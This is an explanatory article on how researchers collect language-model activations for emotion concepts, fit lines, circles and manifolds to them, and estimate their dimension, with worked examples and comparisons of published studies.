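# Fitting low-dimensional manifolds to language-model activations, and what the geometry of emotion representations shows

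## What are activations, directions and manifolds in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It computes many numbers to make that prediction, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some treat the numbers as positions in space. They feed a model many texts about related things, such as different emotions, record the numbers each text produces, and look at whether the resulting points form a recognizable shape, such as a line, a loop or separate clumps. Emotions are an attractive subject because psychologists had mapped human emotion concepts decades before language models existed, so researchers can compare the model's arrangement with the human one. A match would reveal something about how the model encodes concepts such as anger or calm, but it would not settle whether the model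 feels them.

### From text to points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42; both models are openly available and appear often in this research. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

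An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Mistral-7B it contains 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers define a point on a page. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 points. The same word has different activations in different sentences because the layers add information from the preceding text.

A single activation carries a great deal besides the concept of interest, including grammar, topic and position in the sentence. Researchers therefore average. The centroid of a concept is the mean of all the activations collected for it, and if the sentences have little in common except that concept, much of the rest cancels out. (Anthropic's "emotion vectors" are centroids with the average over all the emotions subtracted.)

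### A few tools

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two directions picked at random in a space this large are usually nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most (PC1), then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation (PC2), and so on. Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a flat picture of the cloud, which can hide its shape in other directions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) added the third component to a published plot in which the months of the year form a circle, and found that the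 circle also weaves up and down along that component.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with the weights trained to predict a label or a quantity. Its results depend on which label or quantity the researcher chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

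A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so researchers also steer the model by changing its activations as it runs and observing the output. In the usual method, as described in *The World Inside Neural Networks* by the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and add the difference to the model's activations as a "truthfulness" vector.

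Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can miss other relations. For example, points that form a perfectly symmetrical V have a correlation of zero. A permutation test checks whether a result could be due to chance. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) rotated and scaled a model's layout of emotions to fit human ratings as closely as possible, then shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times and refitted each time. If hardly any shuffled version fits as well as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the fit, but the test doesn't show which other explanation is right.

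### Concepts as directions

In the simplest account, a model stores a concept as a direction. The idea goes back to vectors for single words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which would mean that one fixed vector leads from male words to their female counterparts. Lee and colleagues point out that such findings depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one.

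The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims in it. The first is that each concept lies along a line, with distance along the line giving the concept's strength. The second is that an activation is the sum of a few vectors, each representing a concept, drawn from a very large set. The set can contain more vectors than the space has dimensions because the vectors need only be almost perpendicular and few concepts are present at once, so they interfere little with each other. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

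The strong version of the hypothesis is that models represent *all* the features they use as directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. Lee and colleagues consider the weak version, that models represent *some* features this way, so hard to refute that it barely counts as a hypothesis. They would have every such claim specify the model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset it applies to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

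### Concepts as curves and surfaces

A direction works well for a concept that runs from less to more, but poorly for the months, which form a cycle where December is next to January. On the manifold view, a family of concepts lies on a low-dimensional curve or surface in activation space, and each position on it corresponds to a particular value of the concept.

Modell and colleagues give the view a mathematical form. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years of a century with the number of years separating each pair. They then assume that values and directions in activation space match one to one, without jumps. The shape in activation space is therefore connected in the same way as the feature. A range of values becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a set of separate values stays a set of separate points. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI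 model, they isolated the year-related part of the activations for 1900 to 1999. The points formed a bending curve, and their order along it matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Although a straight line could represent every year in a century, Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve makes more functions of the year available to later layers, whose basic operation is the weighted sum. If the years lie on a straight line, a weighted sum can produce only quantities that rise or fall steadily with the year. If separate coordinates instead hold the year, its square and its cube, the points trace a curve through three dimensions, and a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of the year, including one that peaks mid-century. A weighted sum can still recover the year itself from this curve, so a successful linear probe is not evidence that the underlying shape is straight.

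If cosine similarity between nearby points falls as the distance between the values they represent grows, then length along the manifold is proportional to the distance between the concept's values, though straight-line distance through the surrounding space may not be.

The two views overlap more than their names suggest, and part of the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call their multi-dimensional features "linear" because each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

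### Seven points on a circle

A small example shows how one shape can have three different dimensions. Take a concept with seven values in a repeating cycle (researchers have reported such a ring for the days of the week), and suppose the centroid for value *k* is

p(k) = c + r · cos(360° × k/7) · u + r · sin(360° × k/7) · v

where c is the centre, r the radius, and u and v are two perpendicular vectors of length 1, each with 4,096 coordinates. Writing down any of the seven points takes 4,096 numbers. All seven lie in the flat plane that u and v define, so the shape spans two linear dimensions, and PCA would find two components with equal variance and nothing in the rest. To say where a point sits on the circle takes only the angle, so the intrinsic dimension of the circle is one.

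The choice among these descriptions affects distance measurements, steering and probing. With a radius of 1, neighbouring points are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 apart along the circle. Points three steps apart are 1.95 apart in a straight line but 2.69 along the circle. Only the distance along the circle, called the geodesic distance, is three times the distance between neighbours. Linear steering between those two points follows the straight line, which passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from any of the seven centroids. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) proposes following the curve instead. A probe along u alone measures the cosine of the angle, so it gives the same value for points 1 and 6. And because the two components have equal variance, PC1 could point in any direction within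 the plane, so a label such as "PC1 is the meaning of this circle" would be arbitrary.

The circle in this example is an assumption, because the researcher has only seven centroids and draws the curve between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that the points on the curve between centroids also represent something, such as intermediate values of the concept. This belief may be false even when the fitted curve looks perfect.

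### The human map of emotion

Psychologists commonly describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Excitement and contentment are both pleasant, and fear and gloom are both unpleasant, but excitement and fear are higher in arousal.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that emotion concepts fall around a circle whose two axes are pleasure and arousal. The evidence came from 28 English words, including "happy", "tense", "bored" and "serene". In one study, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and placed the categories around a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. From the sorting, Russell computed an angle for each word, with pure pleasure at 0° and pure arousal at 90°. Happy was at 8°, excited at 49°, tense at 93°, miserable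 at 189°, sleepy at 272° and calm at 316°.

That procedure assumes a circle, so Russell also used one that does not. A second group of 34 students grouped similar words together, and a scaling program placed the words so that similar ones were close. Two dimensions fitted far better than one, a third added little, and the words again lay roughly in a ring. Direct ratings of pleasure and arousal gave nearly the same layout, and any one of the three layouts accounted for 94–95% of the variance in another. Russell noted that a disk would be a better image than a circle, since mild feelings belong near the middle. He also noted that the axes could be rotated by 45°, to run from depression to excitement and from distress to contentment, and would describe the arrangement equally well.

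Later work often found a different shape. When people rate their reactions to emotional pictures, for example, arousal tends to be lowest for neutral pictures and to rise towards both the pleasant and the unpleasant extreme, forming a V. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx, Russell and colleagues, 2013) examined eight sets of self-reports and found a weak but consistent V on average, with large differences between people. *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* studied 8,590 people in 33 societies, who each recalled a moment. Their arousal rose with pleasantness but not with unpleasantness, which fits neither a symmetrical V nor full independence of valence and arousal.

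Those studies concern what people feel, whereas language-model research mostly borrows ratings of words. Three sets recur:

- Russell and Mehrabian's ratings of emotion terms, from 1977, on pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). Russell drew on them for the circumplex paper, where at least 27 people had rated each word.
- The Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999. It covers 1,034 words on a nine-point scale, according to the overview in *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019).
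- The NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance lexicon (NRC-VAD), which Mohammad published in 2018, with about 20,000 words. Annotators saw four words at a time and picked the two that fitted a scale best and worst, as *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) explains, and their choices became scores from 0 to 1.

The reference sets of emotion words differ in shape. Across Russell's 28 words, valence and arousal had a correlation of 0.03, and the words form a ring. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) notes that NRC-VAD as a whole forms a V. The choice of words probably explains part of the difference. "Droopy", "tired", "sleepy" and "calm" fill the bottom of Russell's circle, and a list without them would leave a gap there. A model's layout may therefore look more like a circle or more like a V depending on which emotions a researcher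 includes.

Even so, emotions offer a check that most concept families lack. Choi and Weber note that findings about the geometry of representations are hard to validate because nobody knows the true shape in advance. A researcher who fits a surface to activations for professions, for example, can judge it only by whether it looks sensible. For emotions, the researcher can also test whether the fitted shape matches ratings that people gave without reference to any model.

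The check has two limits. First, valence and arousal leave out a good deal. For example, Russell's circle puts "angry" and "afraid" close together, so a good match on these two axes is little help in understanding how a model tells anger from fear. Second, the model learned from text that people wrote, so its geometry is not wholly independent of the human map. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* gives this as the reason the two are similar. Agreement with the ratings is therefore good evidence that a model has learned how people organise emotion words, but much weaker evidence that it processes emotions as people do.

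## How is a cloud of activations collected for a set of concepts?

A centroid depends on which texts the model reads, which tokens go into the average and what the researcher subtracts afterwards. For emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed method, which was used on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several later papers copy the method in part, and their departures from it sometimes change the result.

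### The recipe for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Sonnet 4.5 write stories of about a paragraph in which a character experiences the emotion but the text never names it. Each emotion got 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Because the emotions share topics, a topic such as a job interview adds roughly the same amount to every centroid, and a later subtraction removes it.

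The model then read the stories while the researchers recorded the residual stream at every layer. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion should be apparent by the 50th. Write h(s, t) for the activation at token t of story s, at one fixed layer. The calculation has four steps:

1. a(s) = the average of h(s, t) over all tokens from t = 50 on. This gives one point per story.
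2. m(e) = the average of a(s) over the 1,200 stories for emotion e. This is the centroid.
3. r(e) = m(e) − M, where M is the average of the 171 centroids.
4. v(e) = r(e) − (r(e) · p₁) p₁ − … − (r(e) · p_K) p_K. This is the final emotion vector.

The fourth step is needed because the raw vectors r(e) sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied PCA to the resulting activations. The vectors p₁ to p_K are the leading components, with K just large enough to account for 50% of the variance. The dot product r(e) · p₁ is the length of r(e) along p₁, so the formula removes the part of each emotion vector that lies along the main directions of variation in neutral text.

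### Three emotions in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the centroids were joy (5, 4), fear (1, 3) and calm (3, 8). Subtracting their average, (3, 5), gives the raw vectors joy (2, −1), fear (−2, −2) and calm (0, 3). The cosine similarity between joy and fear is 0.84 before the subtraction, because both centroids contain the large part that all the stories share, and −0.32 afterwards.

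Now suppose that the neutral texts vary only along the second coordinate, perhaps because it tracks how slowly a passage moves. There is one component to remove, p₁ = (0, 1), and removing it leaves joy (2, 0), fear (−2, 0) and calm (0, 0). Joy and fear have become exact opposites, and calm has disappeared. If pace is only a matter of style, this is the right outcome. If a slow pace is part of how the model represents calm, the cleanup has destroyed real information, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two cases. (With thousands of coordinates, a vector would rarely vanish altogether.)

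The third step also has the side effect of making cosine similarities between emotion vectors depend on the list of emotions. For example, adding grief at (−1, 5) moves the average to (2, 5). The raw vectors for joy and calm become (3, −1) and (1, 3), and their cosine similarity goes from −0.45 to 0, although neither centroid has moved. Straight-line distances between centroids do not depend on the list.

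The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted the average activation for neutral stories, whereas Anthropic subtracts the average across emotions. With the neutral baseline, no pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine similarity. In the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the similarity between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. As an explanation, Jeong points out that all activations in such models tend to lie in a narrow cone. The baseline probably contributes too, because anything that emotional stories share and neutral ones lack stays in every vector.

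### How much the cleanup changes

Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors, and that the projection mainly reduced token-to-token fluctuation. They expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated Anthropic's method on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories or neutral transcripts, so Hollowell used the published prompts to generate 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had described its layer only as "about two-thirds of the way through the model", so Hollowell used layer 31 of 46. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, but nobody else checked those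 judgements.

In Gemma, the projection removed 18% of the variance of the raw vectors. It raised the correlation with human ratings of valence by 0.04 and of arousal by 0.05. The projection therefore seems to matter fairly little, at least at this layer and with this many stories.

### Other recipes

Other groups have changed nearly every step. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) followed Anthropic's design on a much smaller scale. Choi and Weber used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments that human raters labelled as neutral or with emotions from a list of 27.

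| Study | Text | Texts per emotion | Tokens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | Average from the 50th on | Mean over emotions, then neutral components |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B or Apertus-8B | 9 | Average of all | Neutral components |
| Jeong, main method | Stories by the model under study | 10 | One, midway through the story | Mean of neutral stories |
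| Choi and Weber | Reddit comments inside a classification prompt | 101 to 2,212 (Gemma-2-9B) | Average of all | None |

Averaging over more stories makes a centroid less noisy. If the stories vary independently, the centroid's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a centroid from nine stories has about 11.5 times as much error as one from 1,200.

Van der Ben and colleagues had two models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, each write a set of stories, and then had each model read both sets. Which model wrote the stories made little difference for valence, where the best correlation across layers was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. It made a large difference for arousal, where the best correlations were 0.45 for Apertus and 0.41 for Gemma on Gemma's stories, but only 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's. Both models did better on Gemma's stories, so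 the difference can't be explained by each model reading its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily signs of arousal, but did not test this. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only nine stories per emotion and one set per model, but the result is still a good reason not to attribute a weak arousal axis to the model alone.

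Using human-written comments avoids the stock expressions of emotion that a model may put into its stories, but the topics are no longer balanced across emotions. If people on Reddit express gratitude mostly when someone has answered a question, the centroid for gratitude will be partly a centroid for answered questions. Neutral text can be used for cleanup here too. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes components computed from 12,810 neutral GoEmotions comments. It compares each of its eight emotions with the average of the other seven, which gives the same direction as Anthropic's baseline but a vector 8/7 as long.

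Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether artificial text gives the same centroids as human text. Their artificial text consisted of neutral sentences and versions of them rewritten in several emotions, which holds the topic fixed. They compared each emotion's centroid with its counterpart in eight human-written collections, including GoEmotions, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and language group. This is encouraging, but the joy and fear centroids in the toy case also scored 0.84 before centring, so the result is much stronger evidence of a match if centroids of *different* emotions score far lower. Linear probes in the space built from the artificial sentences classified the human-written texts with an average accuracy of only 39–47%.

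**Which tokens.** Activations can be taken from the last token of a text, which can draw on everything before it, or averaged over all the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) compared the two methods on GoEmotions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It used adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when groupings match the human labels no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The score was 0.171 for the last position and 0.045 for the average over the comment. However, the prompt had asked the model to identify the emotion, so the last position is where the model is about to answer, and activations there may reflect the choice of a label as much as the reading of the comment. Averaging over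 a story avoids this problem, but it mixes the emotion with whatever else the story contains.

Choi and Weber asked the model to pick each comment's emotion from a shuffled list and kept only the comments it got right, about 19.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 13.7% for Mistral-7B. They also required at least 100 correct examples per emotion, which left 20 of the 28 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. Relief, grief, nervousness and embarrassment are among those missing from both, so the filter left fewer categories in some regions of the emotion space before the geometry was analyzed.

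The filter probably also exaggerates the gaps between emotions. Choi and Weber found that misclassified comments lie closer to the boundary between the true emotion and the one the model chose, so discarding them removes many of the points in between. The remaining activations are a reasonable sample of how the model represents emotions it recognises, but they are poor evidence about whether emotions blend into each other.

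The Anthropic method reduces 205,200 stories to 171 centroids, one per emotion. This suppresses noise, but the centroids don't show how much the activations for two emotions overlap. Reichman and colleagues instead looked for the main directions of variation among individual sentences, then used centroids to interpret those directions. Choi and Weber trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two, which takes overlap into account. When they switched to the cosine distance between class averages, the alignment with human ratings remained significant.

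### How far two recipes can disagree

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions for each model and recipe, then compared how the pairs ranked. With one fixed recipe, the rankings from five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters matched closely, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Two different recipes applied to the same model gave nearly unrelated rankings, with correlations of 0.019 for Mistral-7B and 0.033 for Llama-3.1-8B.

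These figures compare two versions of one author's method, although Hollowell cites them as a fall in "cross-study agreement". Both versions have the model write the stories, but they differ in eight settings, including the layer, the token, the baseline, the wording of the prompts and the number of stories. One version used ten samples where the other used one, and a vector from one sample may be noisy enough to bring the correlation close to zero by itself. Jeong did not vary the settings separately. The paper is also inconsistent about whether one version ran at 8-bit or 16-bit numerical precision, so there may be a ninth difference.

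Two further comparisons in the paper are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Agreement between vectors from passages the model read and vectors from stories it wrote was 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama, but the token, layer and baseline also changed. Agreement between vectors collected at 16-bit and 8-bit precision was 0.22 and 0.53, but the model was writing its own stories, so the lower precision probably changed the text as well as the activations. Hollowell had the model read the same stories at 16-bit and 32-bit precision and found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

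So 0.02 to 0.03 is not an estimate of how well two careful studies would agree. Hollowell's result suggests they would agree better, since a close copy of Anthropic's recipe gave a similar geometry in a different company's model. Jeong's results do support treating a difference between two studies as weak evidence about their models until someone has run both models through the same recipe.

### Where the vectors respond most strongly

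One way to check a vector is to run the model on new text and find the tokens whose activations project furthest along it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with large public document collections and found high projections on text that illustrates the corresponding emotion. They also wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken, and the emotion vectors' activation changed with the danger. This is good evidence that the vectors respond to more than individual words.

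Hollowell examined the peaks in 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens). For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the strongest token was a numeral, punctuation, white space or a function word such as "the". Hollowell calls this a minimum, because the remaining peaks fall on content words that may also be irrelevant. Many of the numerals come from one collection of chat transcripts that replaces names with codes such as "NAME_1". The code often appears in an emotional passage, but the peak falls on the digit. Related emotions also share peaks. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peak on the same token of the same document, and Hollowell describes the fear family, at its extremes, as "a single racing-heart detector".

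As a control, Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure. The random directions peaked on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Much of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme values, though the emotion vectors do somewhat better than random directions.

Hollowell also took the 20 documents with the highest activation for each emotion. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the emotion's own word, and activation peaked on that word in 9 of the 148, or 6.1%. That rate is well above chance. The top documents average about 1,150 tokens, so if the word appears once, a token picked at random would match it less than 0.1% of the time. There is little reason to expect a higher rate, since the recipe averages over long stretches of stories that never use the word. The low rate is a strong argument against inferring a vector's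 meaning from its top tokens, but only weak evidence against the vectors themselves.

Two of Hollowell's other checks are less informative than they look. The first found that emotion vectors with similar directions tend to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs, but two vectors that point almost the same way will give almost the same projection for any activation. The second used Anthropic's 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, and the correct vector never had the highest raw projection. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the scenarios, the correct one was always among the top 15 of 171. Hollowell introduced that correction only after the first test had failed, and treats the result as a clue about differing baselines rather than a finding.

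## How is the dimension of the cloud measured, and how is it mapped?

Each point in a cloud of activations has thousands of coordinates, but the points may differ from each other in only a few ways. Measures of dimension estimate that number. Mapping methods place the points in one, two or three dimensions so that people can see how they are arranged. Both can mislead when there are few points, as is usual with emotion centroids.

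### Counting flat directions

PCA gives the variance of the cloud along each component. Most papers call these variances eigenvalues, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the cloud's spectrum. Suppose a cloud has variances of 6, 3 and 1 along three components and none along any other. The first two components account for 90% of the total, so a researcher would call the cloud two-dimensional if they wanted to keep 80% of the variance, and three-dimensional if they wanted to keep 95%.

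The participation ratio needs no such threshold. Writing λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the eigenvalues, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which for this cloud is 10² / (36 + 9 + 1) = 2.17. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Very small eigenvalues hardly affect it. A fourth component with a variance of 0.01 would raise the strict count from 3 to 4, but the participation ratio only from 2.17 to 2.18.

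The ratio comes out too low when there are few points. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for large samples, under some assumptions about how the data vary:

1 / estimate ≈ 1 / (number of points) + 1 / (number of recorded coordinates) + 1 / (true value)

With 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 50, the rule gives about 14 for 20 points and about 38 for 171 points. Most of the bias comes from terms in the formula that multiply a point by itself, and Chun and colleagues remove this bias by averaging only products of different points. They tried the correction on activations from a Llama 3 model for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right places. Comparisons between layers therefore seem safer than the values themselves, as long as the number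 of points is the same.

### The ceiling for a small set of concepts

Two points always lie on a line, three always lie in a plane, and *n* points always lie in a flat space of at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Subtracting the average from *n* emotion vectors makes them add up to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. The 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore span at most 170 dimensions, however many coordinates the model has.

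The participation ratio reaches this ceiling when all the points are equally far apart. Three such points form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. Swapping any two of the points leaves the shape unchanged, so no direction can have more variance than another. If each of the *n* − 1 directions has variance λ, then

PR = ((n − 1)λ)² / ((n − 1)λ²) = n − 1

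A high participation ratio may therefore mean only that the model separates every concept from every other about equally well.

This probably explains much of a result from Choi and Weber, who found a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, where the maximum is 19. They used classifier accuracies as distances. These averaged above 0.9 at every layer and cannot exceed 1, so most must have been nearly equal. In Mistral-7B, where the classifiers did worse, the ratio was between 9 and 14 for 16 emotions, where the maximum is 15. Near-equal distances would produce a flat spectrum even without noise, though Choi and Weber attribute it to noise and to variation unrelated to the task.

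A high ratio also doesn't rule out an important axis. If 20 points vary equally in 19 directions, tripling the variance along one of them, which might be valence, lowers the ratio only from 19 to 21² / 27 = 16.3. A low value is more informative, because separation alone would not produce it. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* reports the effective rank, another soft count of dimensions, for the centroids of 28 categories in seven models. It was roughly 8 to 12, out of a maximum of 27, so those centroids are clearly not all equally far apart.

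### Counting coordinates along a curve

The participation ratio counts linear directions, so it gives 2 for the ring of weekdays, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. Nearest-neighbour methods are designed to estimate the intrinsic dimension, using regions so small that a curved surface is almost flat within them.

The best-known method, from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017), uses only two distances per point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. Their ratio is μ = r₂ / r₁. If the points are scattered evenly at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. In *d* dimensions, a ball with 1/m the radius has 1/m^d the volume, so the chance that μ is greater than *m* is 1/m^d. For example, the chance that the second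 neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is one in two on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

It follows that ln μ, the natural logarithm of the ratio, averages 1/d. Turning this round gives an estimate from N points:

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, suppose four points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6. The two nearest neighbours of the point at 0 are at distances 1 and 4, so its ratio is 4. The ratios for the other points are 3, 1.5 and 2.5. The natural logarithms of the four ratios add up to 3.81. Dividing the number of points by this sum gives an estimate of 4 / 3.81 = 1.05, close to the line's true dimension of 1.

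Four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 also lie on a line, but their estimated dimension is 2.89. The two inner points each have two neighbours at the same distance, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. For the seven evenly spaced weekdays, every ratio is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens with *n* centroids that are all the same distance from one another. The method assumes that the points are scattered at random, but the points for a short list of distinct concepts usually aren't.

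The estimator does well on large random samples. Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using the average logarithm. With 2,500 points, they obtained 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates the estimator a top performer among methods that treat the data as locally flat.

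Noise is a bigger problem. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane. The estimated dimension was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose with larger samples, because neighbouring points became close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend repeating the calculation on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gride, a version of the method that compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. Gride is less affected by noise and can show how the estimate changes with scale.

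A linear dimension larger than the intrinsic dimension suggests a curved shape, but only if the estimate of the intrinsic dimension is reliable. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, argues that measurements of 88 fossil teeth lie on a one-dimensional ring, although PCA needs two components to describe them. The ring appeared clearly only with cosine distance, which ignores how far a point is from the origin. Cosine distance would make even a filled disc around the origin look like a ring, so PCA's count of two may well be right.

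### What the estimates for language models measure

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the two-neighbour formula to six older models, using about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text. The estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers, with peaks ranging from 19.2 in the smallest GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B, although the activations had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. A related estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8 on the same activations, so the result depended more on the estimator than on the model.

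Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model about 2,000 descriptions of characters to play, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged each character's activations over 40 questions. This averaging makes their data more like emotion centroids. Two estimators gave intrinsic dimensions between 15 and 23, depending on the model and layer, and differed by at most two.

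*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows on artificial data that these estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises. Similar estimates of about 20 dimensions from different datasets may partly reflect that limit, so they don't establish that language models use about 20 dimensions for many kinds of content.

The choice of texts can also change the result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 activations for nouns with 10,000 for prepositions in Qwen3-8B. The nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer. But when each set contained 25 different words, with 400 contexts per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

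The estimate in that comparison depended on each point's 64th and 128th neighbours. The original preposition activations came from about 43 words, roughly 230 per word, so all 128 neighbours of a point could be the same word in other contexts. The noun activations came from more than 2,600 words, about four per word, so nearly all of a point's neighbours had to be other nouns. The first comparison therefore set variation within single prepositions against variation across the whole class of nouns. Osman and colleagues show that the switch from one kind of variation to the other begins when the number of neighbours equals the number of activations per word, and they found it where predicted in all eight models they tested.

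The same could happen with Anthropic's 1,200 stories per emotion. If stories about one emotion lie closer to each other than to the rest, a nearest-neighbour estimate on individual stories will mostly measure differences among stories about the same emotion, such as fear, rather than differences between emotions, such as fear and anger. Using only the centroids avoids this but leaves at most 171 points.

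Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. A layer of a network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can reduce the true intrinsic dimension but cannot increase it. Yet estimates commonly rise over the early layers, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in those layers, which pushes the ratio of the distances towards 1 and raises the estimate.

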